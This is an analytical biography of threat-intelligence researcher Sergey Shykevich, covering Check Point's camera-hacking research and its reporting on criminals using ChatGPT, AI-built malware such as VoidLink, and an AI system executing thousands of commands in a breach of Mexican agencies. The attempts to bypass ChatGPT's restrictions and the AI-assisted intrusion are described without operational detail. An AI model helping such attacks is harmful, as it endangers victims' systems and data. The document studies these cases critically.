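# Sergey Shykevich: career in threat intelligence and public role on AI-enabled cybercrime

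## Career from military intelligence to Check Point Research

Sergey Shykevich leads threat intelligence at Check Point Research (CPR), the part of the Israeli security company Check Point Software Technologies that investigates attacks and publishes the findings. Before joining the company, he worked in military intelligence and at Q6 Cyber, a firm that sells banks information about the criminals who target them. Journalists began to quote him widely in January 2023, when Check Point reported that criminals were using ChatGPT to write malicious code.

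Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of evidence about who attacks computer systems, how and why, so that defenders can prepare. The attackers, known in the field as threat actors, may be criminals, state-backed teams or political activists. Much of the evidence is telemetry, the records of traffic and blocked attacks that a security company's products send back to it. If one customer's firewall blocks an unfamiliar attack, the company can look for the same pattern among its other customers. Telemetry is good evidence that an attack was attempted but much weaker evidence of who attempted it. Analysts also read underground forums, the online boards where criminals trade stolen data, malicious software (malware), services and advice, and may learn there of a new tool before anyone has used it. But forum members boast and cheat one another, and an advertisement for a tool does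 not prove that it works.

### Military intelligence and Q6 Cyber

Shykevich has outlined his career at least twice, both times in round numbers. In an interview that Check Point published in late 2023, he said he had worked in threat intelligence for 15 years. He had spent ten years in military intelligence, in "various positions, mostly related to cyber space intelligence", and around six at private companies, the last two at Check Point. Those two periods add up to about 16 years, not 15, so at least one of the figures is rounded. Counted back from 2023, these figures suggest that he started in about 2008, moved to private companies in about 2017 and joined Check Point in about 2021.

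The second outline appears on an early slide of Shykevich's talk *IP Cameras in Modern Warfare* (2026), available on the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's website. It lists nine years in government and eight in the private sector, which moves the start to about 2009 and the change of sector to about 2018. These one-year shifts are minor, but the government total also fell from ten years to nine, even though that period had ended well before he gave either figure. Rounding would explain the difference, as would a year of overlap that he counted differently the second time. Together, the outlines support a start in about 2008 and a change of sector in 2017 or 2018.

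For the period in between, the agenda for Tel Aviv University's *FraudCON 3.0*, a conference on online fraud held on 27 June 2019, lists Shykevich as "Manager, Cyber Threat Intelligence, Q6 Cyber". Speakers usually supply their own job titles, so this is not quite independent confirmation, but it was written at the time, not in retrospect by Shykevich or by Shykevich's later employer.

The only available description of Shykevich's work in government is one sentence in the speaker biography for a 2026 talk on the same camera research at LABScon, a conference for security researchers. According to the biography, Shykevich led cyber threat intelligence and cyber defence teams in "government organizations" before joining Check Point. The plural is slightly at odds with the 2023 interview, where all ten years were in military intelligence, but it may just be a looser description of the same service.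 These accounts don't include the military unit, rank, exact dates of service, education or country. The Israeli employer and the Tel Aviv conference suggest that the country was Israel.

According to the same biography, Shykevich then led "the threat intelligence and the research" at Q6 Cyber. If the 2023 figures are right, he worked in the private sector for about four years before joining Check Point. Q6 Cyber is the only employer he has named from that period, and it is unknown whether he worked there for all of it.

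Q6 Cyber says it was founded in 2016. It has its headquarters in Miami and, according to its announcement of a partnership with the security company Anomali, a second base in Tel Aviv. Its customers are mostly banks, credit unions and other financial institutions. The firm monitors underground forums, private messaging apps and networks of infected computers controlled by criminals, and warns customers when it finds something relevant to them. For example, a bank that learns its customers' stolen card numbers are for sale can cancel the cards before a buyer uses them. In its publicity, Q6 Cyber claims to have prevented hundreds of millions in fraud since its founding.

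Q6 Cyber calls the territory it monitors the "Digital Underground". *The Digital Underground and Dark Web*, by Robert Villanueva, explains that the firm chose this term because criminals had gradually moved some of their business off the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software, to escape police tracking. A company that watched only dark-web forums would therefore miss a growing share of the trade. Villanueva wrote as the leader of Q6 Cyber's Cyber Threat Intelligence Division, a role that seems to overlap with the one Shykevich describes as his own. The two may have held the post at different times, or run different teams under similar names.

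No known Q6 Cyber publication carries Shykevich's name. The only known trace of Shykevich's work from those years is the title of the twenty-minute FraudCON lecture, "Even Idiots can do Fraud". The title suggests an interest in how little skill fraud requires, which was also the concern behind Check Point's 2023 ChatGPT report, but it is not enough to establish what the lecture covered.

### Titles and tasks at Check Point

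Shykevich has appeared under three titles at Check Point. In the late-2023 interview he called himself Threat Intelligence Group Manager for Check Point Research, and the introduction to another Check Point interview from the same period, *What you need to know about AI (and it might surprise you)*, gives him the same title. *We See Threats Before They Hit*, a November 2025 Check Point blog post about a Reddit question-and-answer session, calls him "Head of Threat Intelligence Group". Both other versions date from 2026.

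| Date | Title | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Threat Intelligence Group Manager | Interviews, Check Point and Check Point |
| November 2025 | Head of Threat Intelligence Group | Blog post, Check Point |
| 2026, with data to 20 April | Threat Intelligence Group Manager | Slides, Shykevich |
| 2026 | Director of Threat Intelligence | LABScon biography, Shykevich |

The titles "manager", "head" and "director" could all describe the same job. No source reports that Shykevich was promoted, and "manager" appeared again in 2026, after "head".

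On the 2026 slides, Shykevich listed the group's subjects as nation-state actors, cybercrime, hacktivists (people who attack computer systems for a political cause) and "technological methods". According to his LABScon biography, he leads the company's monitoring and research on "tactical, operational and strategic levels". Tactical intelligence usually means technical traces that a security product can block, such as a hostile server's address. Operational intelligence concerns how a particular campaign works, and strategic intelligence gives executives and governments a longer-term view.

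Check Point Research (CPR) uses data from Check Point's customers. In the November 2025 post, the company said it could see activity across more than 100,000 gateways (the devices that inspect traffic at the edge of a network) and cloud environments, and elsewhere in the post it gave a figure of 150,000 networks. Both figures come from promotional text, and the company did not explain how they relate. It said this reach helps it spot attacks early, because an attack often appears in one region before it spreads to others. Pedro Drimel Neto, who leads malware analysis at CPR, described days spent taking malware apart to see how it works, following phishing campaigns (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) and writing tools to automate detection.

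In that session, Shykevich spoke about attribution, which means working out who is behind an attack. He said hacktivists flood government and company websites with traffic to knock them offline, and criminals use the same technique to extort money. Analysts can try to tell them apart by what they want, but the groups also work together. "Motivations help, but collaboration blurs the lines," he said. He also argued for sharing findings with competitors. Check Point passes technical traces of attacks to other vendors, police and national emergency response teams, which partly makes up for each company seeing only its own customers.

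SecurityBrief's archive page *Sergey Shykevich stories* has the earliest dated example of the group's work, a report of 8 April 2022 on CPR's finding that spies had begun using documents about the war in Ukraine as bait. That date also fits an arrival at Check Point in about 2021. The page's other item, from 31 August 2023, covers the FBI's takedown of Qakbot, a criminal malware network that had infected some 700,000 computers. When war broke out between Israel and Hamas later that year, the group began studying the actors attacking that region and tried to work out which were state teams and which were hacktivists. In the second 2023 interview, Shykevich explained this focus by saying that methods that start in a war zone may soon spread, as they had from Ukraine.

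Artificial intelligence was one of several topics in his account of 2023. He also said that ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' data and demand payment, were now attacking Linux as well as Windows. Many organisations run their most important servers on Linux, and losing those can do more harm than losing a hundred laptops. Infected USB sticks were coming back too, he said, perhaps because companies had become better at protecting their email and networks.

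### The camera research of 2026

The group's research on hacked cameras shows how it uses telemetry to support a claim about a government. Internet-connected cameras overlook streets, car parks and building entrances, and many owners never change the factory password or install updates. An intruder can easily get a live view of a place that may otherwise be hard to see. Shykevich traced the research to the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when attempts to hack cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision rose by 1,200% in Israel. His slide gave no baseline, so the number of attempts is unclear.

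People in Israel had the same worry at the time. The Record quoted Refael Franco, a former Israeli cybersecurity official, in *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes*. He had told a radio interviewer that Iranians had spent the previous two or three days trying to connect to cameras to find out where their missiles had landed. Soldiers call this battle damage assessment, which means checking what a strike hit before deciding whether and where to fire again.

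War resumed on 28 February 2026, and four days into it Check Point Research published *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026). From the first hours of fighting, the team had seen a sharp rise in attempts to break into cameras in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus. On 1 March it saw more attempts, aimed at particular areas of Lebanon. The attackers looked for known flaws in cameras from the Chinese manufacturers Hikvision and Dahua, which had already released updates fixing all of them. An earlier wave hit Israel and Qatar on 14 and 15 January, when Iran briefly closed its airspace, reportedly because it expected an American strike. Others came around 24 January, when the head of US Central Command visited Israel, and at the beginning of February.

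What CPR observed, then, was attempts. It gave no count of the cameras that the attackers actually got into.

CPR attributed the activity to Iran based on the machines it came from. The traffic arrived through a combination of rented servers and the exit points of commercial VPN services, which hide customers' addresses by routing their traffic through the provider's computers. CPR was already tracking this combination and assessed that several Iran-linked actors used it. A single VPN exit point would be weak evidence because many unrelated customers share it, so the attribution depends on the combination and on what CPR already knew about the servers. CPR's report did not include that earlier knowledge, so outsiders have to take this step largely on trust.

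CPR presented the link to missiles as a further inference, writing that its findings were "consistent with the assessment" that Iran uses hacked cameras to support missile operations, "potentially in some cases prior to missile launches", and to judge the damage afterwards. Iranian missiles were also reaching most of the countries whose cameras were targeted, and the surge in targeting came as the fighting began. Earlier, in June 2025, Iran had reportedly taken over a street camera facing Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science just before a ballistic missile hit the institute.

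This makes damage assessment a plausible explanation, but it does not establish that anyone in Iran's missile forces viewed images from the cameras. A state at war has other uses for cameras in its opponents' cities, and general spying on those countries would produce much the same geographic pattern. CPR's suggestion that camera scans might give early warning of a strike is less well supported. The January wave came more than six weeks before the war, so it would have been a poor guide to when strikes would begin. Risky Bulletin's *Iranian hackers are scanning for security cameras to aid missile strikes* dates the spike to Monday 2 March, when Iran was already launching missiles and drones. Activity on the day of a strike fits damage assessment at least as well as preparation.

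News coverage dropped much of CPR's caution. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, according to the researchers, the hacking had preceded missile attacks. ASIS International's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says* opened by stating as fact that states were using hacked cameras to assess damage or correct their aim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Surge in Attacks on Surveillance Cameras Linked to Iranian Hackers* kept the word "may" in the claim about early warning, but described the use of cameras as Iran's "established military doctrine", which CPR had presented only as an assessment. Shykevich's colleague Gil Messing was more careful in L'Orient Today, saying that the images were "likely" for damage assessment, or for learning a target's routines beforehand. The same article mentioned reports in the *Financial Times* and elsewhere that Israel had used hacked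 cameras in Tehran to plan the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. If those reports are right, the practice is not unique to Iran, and CPR's interpretation is more plausible than it would be on scanning data alone.

CPR published the March findings as a team, and Shykevich presented them to other specialists. His slides extend the daily counts past a ceasefire to 20 April and add examples from other countries. One slide describes Ink Dragon, a China-linked group that uses its victims' systems to relay attacks on others, and also mentions compromised surveillance cameras in a major Asia-Pacific capital. For Russia, he cited a *Guardian* report from May 2025 on alleged hacking at border crossings to disrupt aid to Ukraine.

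Another slide breaks down the cameras that attackers exploit by manufacturer: 42% are Hikvision, 17% TP-Link, 10% Dahua and the rest other brands. These figures are hard to reconcile with the March report, in which the Iranian infrastructure had interacted only with Hikvision and Dahua cameras, unless the percentages cover a wider set of attackers or the pattern had changed by April. Shykevich did not specify on the slide whether either was the case.

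In his LABScon summary, he kept the March wording almost intact, writing that scans "potentially" precede missile launches and that the indicator "may" be useful. The wording on the other deck's "Takeaways" slide is more direct: "Cameras are now an integrated part of military warfare." However certain the link to missile launches is, his advice to camera owners still applies. He recommends taking cameras off the public internet, replacing default passwords, installing updates, and keeping cameras on a separate network so that an intruder cannot use one to reach everything else.

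## Reporting on criminals' first uses of ChatGPT

Three years before the camera research, it took Shykevich about six weeks to become one of the people journalists went to for comment on AI and crime. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could also write computer code, on 30 November 2022. CPR published a demonstration of its own on 19 December, a report on criminals' use of the chatbot on 6 January 2023, and a short notice about Russian-speaking forums roughly a week later. Shykevich gave reporters a comment each time.

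### The December demonstration

In *OpwnAI* (2022), CPR researchers Sharon Ben-Moshe, Gil Gekker and Golan Cohen tested whether AI could supply every part of an attack. They used ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's system for turning plain-English requests into code. Their rule was to write no code themselves and only put together what the two systems produced. ChatGPT wrote an email posing as a web-hosting company and, after several rounds of revision, the malicious contents of an Excel file to go with it. Codex wrote a program that would give an attacker control of the victim's computer. The researchers conceded that simple procedures could stop the attack. They also had Codex write two small tools for defenders.

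The same day, Techeconomy's *ChatGPT Produces Malicious Emails and Code* (2022) quoted Shykevich as saying that "anyone with minimal resources and zero knowledge in code" could now easily exploit ChatGPT. The experiment had not tested that, because Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen were security researchers who knew what an attack needs and could tell a poor answer from a usable one. Their results showed how little code an expert now had to write, but were weak evidence of what a beginner could do. The three had nevertheless made a similar claim, writing that such tools could help less-skilled attackers "effortlessly launch cyber-attacks".

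### Three forum posts

*OPWNAI*, which Check Point Research published on 6 January 2023, covered what criminals said they had already done with ChatGPT. The team looked through "several major underground hacking communities" and described three threads in detail.

The earliest case dates from 21 December, when a forum member called USDoD posted a script and stressed that it was his first. When another member remarked that it looked like OpenAI's code, USDoD confirmed that the AI had given him a "nice [helping] hand" in finishing it. CPR examined the script and found a jumble of functions for signing, encrypting and decrypting files. It seemed harmless, and it could reverse its own encryption. CPR thought someone could easily turn it into ransomware, but would first have to modify it and fix errors in the code.

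USDoD may have been new to programming, but he was already an established criminal. CPR described him as an active and reputable member of the underground who sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies. He had recently shared what was allegedly the database of InfraGard, an FBI partnership with private companies. His case therefore doesn't show ChatGPT bringing an outsider into crime.

On 29 December another member started a thread called "ChatGPT – Benefits of Malware". He said he was using the chatbot to recreate malware described in research publications, and he shared a program for stealing files. CPR confirmed that the program searched a computer for 12 common file types, such as PDFs and Office documents, and sent copies to the attacker. The program was crude and sent the files without protection, so other people might get hold of them. The same member posted a small program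 that secretly downloaded and ran a common remote-access tool. Someone could adapt it to fetch malware instead.

This is the best supported of the three cases, since CPR found that the file-stealing code did what its author claimed. But he could quite possibly have written something similar without help. He had previously shared hacking scripts, a password-stealing program and pirated Android spyware, and CPR called him "tech-oriented" and thought he was teaching less able criminals.

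The third thread, from New Year's Eve, was about using ChatGPT to build a dark-web marketplace, where criminals trade stolen accounts, payment cards, malware or drugs for cryptocurrency. The poster's example code looked up the current prices of three cryptocurrencies, as many lawful websites do. CPR did not report testing the code. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminals are already using ChatGPT to own you*, the poster wrote that the tutorial was for people too lazy to learn a programming language. This is evidence that the poster intended to help beginners, but it doesn't show that any beginner built a marketplace.

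CPR also mentioned several threads from early January about selling AI-generated art and e-books. It called these schemes fraudulent, though selling AI art on Etsy is not clearly a crime.

### What the posts could support

CPR concluded from some of its cases that "many" of the criminals turning to OpenAI's tools had "no development skills at all". The three threads don't support "many". The person who wrote the file-stealing program could code, and CPR said nothing about the marketplace poster's ability. That leaves USDoD, and the evidence that he was inexperienced is largely his own word. CPR may have had other examples in mind, but it didn't say how many forums it had read or how many relevant posts it had found. The press release was more careful. Global Security Mag's *Check Point Research* (2023) carried a version in which USDoD's post "could mean" that people with little or no skill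 might use ChatGPT to make malicious tools.

CPR's cases may also have come from fewer forums than its description suggests. Forbes' *Armed With ChatGPT, Cybercriminals Build Malware And Plot Fake Girl Bots* (2023) placed the file-stealing program and the encryption script on the same forum. *I, Chatbot* (2023), published on 26 January by the rival threat intelligence company Recorded Future, identified that forum as BreachForums and described a marketplace tutorial there that closely resembles the one from New Year's Eve. If it is the same tutorial, all three of CPR's detailed cases came from one English-language forum.

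What researchers find depends heavily on where they look. In *All the Pieces Matter! (2026)*, a study of the dark-web forum Dread, 62% of AI-related content was in a single hacking section. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing their search terms in advance, as *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime? (2026)* did in searching a large collection of forum posts for a set list of AI-related words. CPR described no such procedure in January 2023. Even a good sample would cover only criminals who post. In *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, researchers at the security company Sophos warned that opinions on forums cannot represent those of all threat actors.

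CPR's evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that, within a month of ChatGPT's release, some criminals were sharing code they credited to it, and that at least one of those programs worked. CPR checked what the code did, but it relied on what the posters said and showed to establish ChatGPT's part in writing it. It reported no victims of any of the three tools.

Recorded Future provided some independent support. Its analysts found about 1,582 references to criminals discussing or sharing code from ChatGPT, including on a leading Russian-language forum, and some of the malware worked. But most of the threads about ChatGPT-written malware seemed speculative. Much of the shared code resembled code that was already public, and the analysts expected most antivirus products to catch it. The analysts still agreed with CPR that ChatGPT made it easier for beginners to start.

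### The press statement and its caveats

CPR cautioned in the January report that the tools were "pretty basic" and that it was "still too early to decide" whether ChatGPT would become a favourite on the dark web. Shykevich said in a press statement that cybercriminals were "finding ChatGPT attractive" and that it could speed up hackers' work by giving them "a good starting point". He also called the tools basic, but said it was only a matter of time before more sophisticated attackers made better use of AI.

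The statement doesn't contradict the report, because criminals can be curious about a product that they later drop. But Global Security Mag's copy of the release omits the warning that it was too early to judge, which may explain why some press coverage omitted it too. TechRadar's *Hackers are using ChatGPT to write malware* and Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Used to Develop New Malicious Tools* both quoted Shykevich calling the tools "pretty basic", but neither mentioned the warning. It did appear in Ars Technica's *ChatGPT is enabling script kiddies to write functional malware* (2023) and Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023), which did not quote him.

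Dark Reading's *Attackers Are Already Exploiting ChatGPT to Write Malicious Code* and a Tech Monitor article added comments from Shykevich to their accounts of the report. The table covers the two caveats and CPR's remark that the encryption script still had errors.

| Outlet | Tools were basic | Too early to judge | Script needed fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ars Technica | No | Yes | Yes |
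| Forbes | Yes | No | No |
| SC Media | Yes | No | No |
| TechRadar | Yes | No | No |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Yes | No | No |
| Tech Monitor | Yes | No | No |
| Dark Reading | No | No | No |

Some outlets also exaggerated the cases. TechRadar wrote of "dangerous malware and ransomware" a few paragraphs before the quotation about basic tools. Dark Reading described the cryptocurrency price checker as an entire automated marketplace. CPO Magazine's *Functioning Malware Written by ChatGPT Spotted on Dark Web* called USDoD's script a basic ransomware tool and added that experienced forum users had confirmed it worked, which CPR had not reported. Ars Technica wrote that some of the forum participants had little or no coding experience. In a very similar sentence for Firstpost, Das (2023) wrote that most of them had little or none.

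### Whose words they were

Shykevich's part in the research is unclear. Check Point Research credits Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen with the December study but names no author for the January report. He ran the threat intelligence group, so he may well have worked on or supervised it, but no source confirms this.

The press statement may not have been Shykevich's own wording either. In the Netherlands, Security Management's *Check Point ziet eerste voorbeelden van door ChatGPT ontwikkelde schadelijke tools* attributed the same sentences to Zahier Madhar, a security engineer at Check Point. In Latin America, The Standard CIO's *ChatGPT un nuevo recurso para los ciberdelincuentes* (2023) attributed most of them to Alejandro Botter, an engineering manager. Check Point apparently wrote one statement and gave it to several spokespeople.

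About a week later, CPR reported that Russian-speaking criminals were discussing how to reach ChatGPT from Russia, which OpenAI did not serve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Try to Bypass ChatGPT's Restrictions For Malicious Purposes* quoted Shykevich as saying that AI could make a hacker "more cost-efficient". The same words appear without his name in Check Point's *Russian Hackers Attempt to Bypass OpenAI’s Restrictions for Malicious Use of ChatGPT*.

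Shykevich's own views are therefore clearer from his interviews. He told SC Media he was surprised to see malicious tools within two to three weeks. He said the entry level for cybercrime would become "extremely low" if people could get working malware without knowing any code. He expected more sophisticated uses, including real hacking campaigns, in the next two to three months. He told Tech Monitor he assumed that more sophisticated and "conservative" criminals would start using ChatGPT with time, but gave no date.

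He was calmer in TechTarget's *How hackers can abuse ChatGPT to create malware*, where he said CPR had not seen the ability to create "something really sophisticated" and that USDoD's script had needed small adjustments to work properly. In a comment in B2B Cyber Security's *Russische Hacker wollen ChatGPT für Angriffe nutzen*, he said he did not expect AI to overturn the threat landscape in the short term. He predicted more mass-produced malware and, above all, better phishing emails. He thought AI could completely change hackers' methods in the long term.

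Shykevich also wanted OpenAI to train its systems to recognise malicious requests and to verify its users' identities, much as online payment companies do. He suggested to SC Media that a digital signature might let police trace malware to the user who had requested it. By his account, OpenAI added new controls within an hour of CPR's post. But he told Forbes that preventing abuse would "unfortunately" take regulation in the end, and he told TechTarget that no safeguard would eliminate abuse entirely.

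### Criticism and reply

The best-known critic was Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher and former writer of banking malware who became famous in 2017 for stopping the WannaCry ransomware. He said in CyberScoop's *Reality check*, published around the start of February 2023, that even with a decade's experience he had needed three hours to get working code out of ChatGPT. He said experts who demonstrated the chatbot did not realise "how much they're contributing", and that someone who had never programmed wouldn't know what to ask for. CyberScoop made the same criticism of CPR's December study, in which the researchers had requested features that only an expert programmer would think of.

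In the same article, Shykevich largely conceded the point. An attacker "has to know what exactly he wants", he said, and simply asking for malware "won't produce anything really useful". A few weeks earlier he had told Dark Reading that a criminal needed no coding experience and "should just know what functionality the malware" required. The two answers are compatible, but the earlier one makes knowing what a program should do sound like a minor condition, while Hutchins regarded it as a large part of the skill.

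In *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023), Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, also objected to the use of forum posts as evidence, calling it "circular reporting". He argued that criminals were discussing ChatGPT because security companies had spent months promoting it as a hacking tool. He compared this to announcing that he had hidden a million dollars in a can of beans, then citing forum posts by people looking for it as proof that the money existed. He sorted the posters he had seen into people selling access to ChatGPT, programmers showing off, and beginners asking why their code didn't work.

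Coverage of the January report cannot have inspired CPR's three threads, because all three appeared before the report. But ChatGPT was already famous by then, and USDoD posted two days after CPR's demonstration, though there is no evidence that he had read it. Hutchins's description better fits what came afterwards. Recorded Future found that USDoD and the user who started the file-stealing thread were citing the coverage, including CPR's report, to raise their standing on BreachForums. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* later concluded that underground interest in generative AI had followed the general market hype.

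Other specialists took positions between those of Hutchins and CPR. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechTarget that attackers already had better tools for making malware and that it would probably take someone knowledgeable to turn ChatGPT's code into a weapon. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was less dismissive, writing in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start" and that it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities.

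In May, Infosecurity Magazine (2023) released a podcast in which Beth Maundrill interviewed Shykevich to "dispel some of the myths" about threat actors' use of AI and to hear what Check Point had observed over the previous six months. The show notes do not list the myths.

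## Judgements on AI and crime, and how they compare with later evidence

By late 2023, criminals had been experimenting with generative AI for about a year, and Shykevich assessed their efforts in two interviews that Check Point published. The interviews are undated, but both probably come from the last three months of 2023, because the first mentions the move into 2024 and the second mentions the war between Israel and Hamas.

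### The view at the end of 2023

Shykevich thought AI had helped criminals far more with deception than with programming. In the first interview, he told Check Point that AI allowed "a level of sophistication that's unprecedented" in phishing and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people). For example, a criminal could now write a perfect phishing email in a language he did not speak. His team also saw criminals using AI to develop malware, but none of it was more sophisticated than what a good programmer could write. He expected AI to produce a new class of malware soon, but added that "we're not there yet".

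In January 2023, Shykevich predicted more sophisticated uses of AI within two to three months, but progress on malware was slower than he expected. He gave no date for his later forecast, so it is harder to test.

He also worried that someone might tamper with a popular AI model to make its answers on a political issue one-sided. He had seen no examples and had no proof, but he assumed that Russia and China were exploring how to do it. He reasoned that changing a model could influence hundreds of millions of people, so in their place he would look into it.

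The second interview was mostly about policy. Shykevich told Check Point that users could not see what shaped a chatbot's output, and mentioned one that had invented a sexual assault by a professor and cited a non-existent *Washington Post* story with a link. He thought AI companies should bear some responsibility and perhaps disclose how they shape outputs. For example, a company that adjusts its model to keep out explicit content should say so.

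Shykevich favoured regulation or watermarking for deepfakes. Watermarking builds a signal into AI-made content so that others can identify it. He did not think public education would ever be enough, and he did not trust the tools for detecting AI-generated content, which he called "far from being accurate". He expected them to improve, though perhaps never to become perfect. Criminals can avoid watermarking by choosing a tool that doesn't add the mark, a limit he partly acknowledged when he asked for it from "at least the responsible" vendors.

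Companies often asked whether they could block generative AI on their networks altogether, because employees had pasted source code and personal data into chatbots. Check Point tried to offer this to customers who wanted it. Shykevich said it was becoming harder, since blocking generative AI would now also mean blocking the search engine Bing. He advised companies to work out the risks and teach employees how they should and shouldn't use the tools.

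### Deception, manipulated models and office use

On 1 January 2024, however, The Next Web (2024) wrote that deepfakes had not yet lived up to researchers' predictions about their use in crime, although it also cited a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud attempts during 2023. That figure came from Onfido, which sells identity checks, and such a steep rise usually starts from a small number.

The technology has since become cheap. SiliconANGLE's *Deepfakes and malware* (2026) described free software that changes a caller's voice in real time and works well enough to have surprised security researchers. Check Point's July 2026 press release cited a finding that highly trained reviewers correctly detected only about 41% of AI-generated faces. This evidence shows how convincing the fakes are, but it doesn't measure how often criminals succeed with them.

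A phishing service called EvilTokens comes closer to what Shykevich described. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the service uses language models to search a victim's stolen emails for payment details and draft fraudulent messages in the victim's style. Another model translates stolen emails for criminals who can't read them. Buyers don't need to know anything about AI. His 2023 judgement on phishing has held up well.

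His suspicion about states has only partial support. Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025) cited "Pravda", a Russia-affiliated disinformation network that produced 3.6 million propaganda articles in 2024. Researchers found that leading chatbots echoed its claims in 33% of responses. The network had apparently influenced the chatbots by publishing material online for them to find, which is easier than hacking a model and changing it. The network's affiliation with Russia also does not show that the Russian state directed the work.

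He seems to have been right that companies would struggle to keep generative AI out. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that organisations were using ten generative AI tools on average in early 2026, and that about one prompt in 31 carried a high risk of leaking sensitive data. The company's 2025 figure was one in 80. Check Point decides what counts as high risk, and it sells software to reduce that risk. The figures also don't measure whether training employees helps.

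### VoidLink and the malware forecast

In April 2025, about a year and a half after the interviews, Check Point Research still described AI-built malware as "maturing". It changed that assessment in *VoidLink*, published on 20 January 2026.

VoidLink is a Linux malware framework, a set of components that an attacker can combine for different jobs. Much of it is built for cloud servers. It can hide deep inside the operating system and has more than 30 plug-ins for use after a break-in. CPR was struck by the quality of the engineering and at first assumed a team had spent months on it.

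The developer then accidentally left a folder on a server open to the public. In it, CPR found source code, planning documents and files generated automatically by the developer's coding tool. The tool was TRAE SOLO, the paid AI assistant in a programming environment made by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The planning documents, written in Chinese, described a project of about 30 weeks for three teams. The earliest was dated 27 November 2025. By 4 December, according to a test record, VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

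Three teams following that plan could not have finished so early. CPR concluded that there were probably no teams, and that one person had asked an AI model to write the plan and then carry it out step by step, while he or she reviewed the results. The code followed the written instructions very closely. When CPR gave the same documents to a model in the same programming environment, it began to produce similar code. This experiment shows that an AI could build VoidLink from the documents, but not how much the developer corrected by hand. The developer also supplied a small codebase to start from, although CPR thinks the AI rewrote all of it.

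Elastic, another security company, analysed leaked VoidLink code in *Illuminating VoidLink* and called Check Point's evidence of AI development "compelling".

CPR called VoidLink the first documented case of truly advanced malware written almost entirely by AI. CPR argued that earlier solid evidence of AI-made malware had come mainly from inexperienced criminals, such as the group FunkSec, or from programs that largely copied existing open-source tools. The claim covers only documented cases. Someone may well have built comparable malware earlier without leaving the plans on an open server, a possibility CPR itself raised.

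In January, the framework was described as "likely" the work of a single individual. In the March digest, Check Point Research stated this as fact without giving new evidence.

VoidLink confirms Shykevich's forecast if two years counts as the near future. It less clearly meets the standard he used in 2023, which was whether AI could produce malware that a good programmer could not. CPR initially took VoidLink for human work, so skilled people could evidently have made it without AI. AI changed how many people and how much time the work took. VoidLink also provides little evidence about what beginners can do with AI, because CPR believes its developer had deep security knowledge.

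Other groups have had more mixed results. SecurityWeek reported that the group GreyVibe left design flaws in its AI-written malware, which let researchers at the security company WithSecure follow its activity for an extended period. The ransomware group The Gentlemen used AI to help build a management tool in three days, according to THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers*, but one member warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing". Marcus Hutchins made much the same objection to CPR's ChatGPT research in 2023.

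### AI in live intrusions

In January 2026, Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* still presented AI mainly as a way to carry out familiar techniques faster and on a larger scale. By July the company had gone further, stating in its *AI Security Report 2026* that AI had "crossed from assistant to operator" and "now runs the operation".

The best evidence for this comes from a breach of nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Investigators recovered records from servers the attacker had used. According to Check Point Research's summary of those records in May, one operator typed 1,088 prompts, and AI executed 5,317 commands across 34 sessions. One commercial AI system helped the operator break in and explore the networks, while a second analysed the stolen data, which included tax, vehicle and patient records.

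These records are much better evidence than a forum post, because they show what the AI did during a real attack. They also show a person at work throughout. The AI executed about five commands for each prompt, which is a lot of delegation, but the operator typed more than a thousand prompts in about seven weeks, so "runs the operation" understates the operator's involvement. Check Point did not make this discovery itself, and its press release attributed the figures to "industry reports".

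Accounts of the attackers differ too. CPR described one operator, while GNET, an academic research network that studies extremism and technology, described a small group. GNET called the hackers relatively unskilled, though with some knowledge of cybersecurity. If that is right, the Mexican breach is better evidence than VoidLink that AI lets weaker attackers do serious damage.

The AI's role varies across the other cases from Check Point Research (CPR). In one criminal campaign, which compromised more than 900 systems, the operator used AI to understand and fix the attack software and to pick out the most valuable victims, but the AI did not carry out the break-ins directly. In another case, CPR noted in a weekly bulletin that a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI tools in attacks on 600 network devices in 55 countries.

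Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, a post about the May digest, claimed that AI-enabled attacks had moved into "routine criminal deployment". The handful of cases in the digest establish that criminals have used AI in damaging attacks, but they are too few to show that the practice is routine.

### What forum monitoring misses

Check Point Research (CPR) found its 2023 cases by reading forums. In the March 2026 digest, CPR warned that this method misses some of the most important activity. Most of the evidence it could see came from forums, whose users typically asked a chatbot for malware as if typing into a search engine. CPR wrote that attackers who combined real expertise with disciplined use of AI "leave far fewer traces in open forums".

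Skilled developers have little reason to post, because they don't need tutorials and discussing a new tool in public may draw attention to it. Analysts who count forum posts therefore learn more about curious and less able criminals than about the most dangerous ones. In TechRadar's *Weaponized AI could be the biggest security threat facing your business*, for instance, the security company Group-IB reported a 371% increase in first-time dark-web posts that mentioned AI-related keywords, but some of the people posting may never attack anyone.

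Finished malware may not reveal that AI helped make it. Check Point Research (CPR) learned of the AI's part in VoidLink only because of an open folder. In May, CPR added that attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, rather than the victims' own defences, had exposed every operation in its latest digest.

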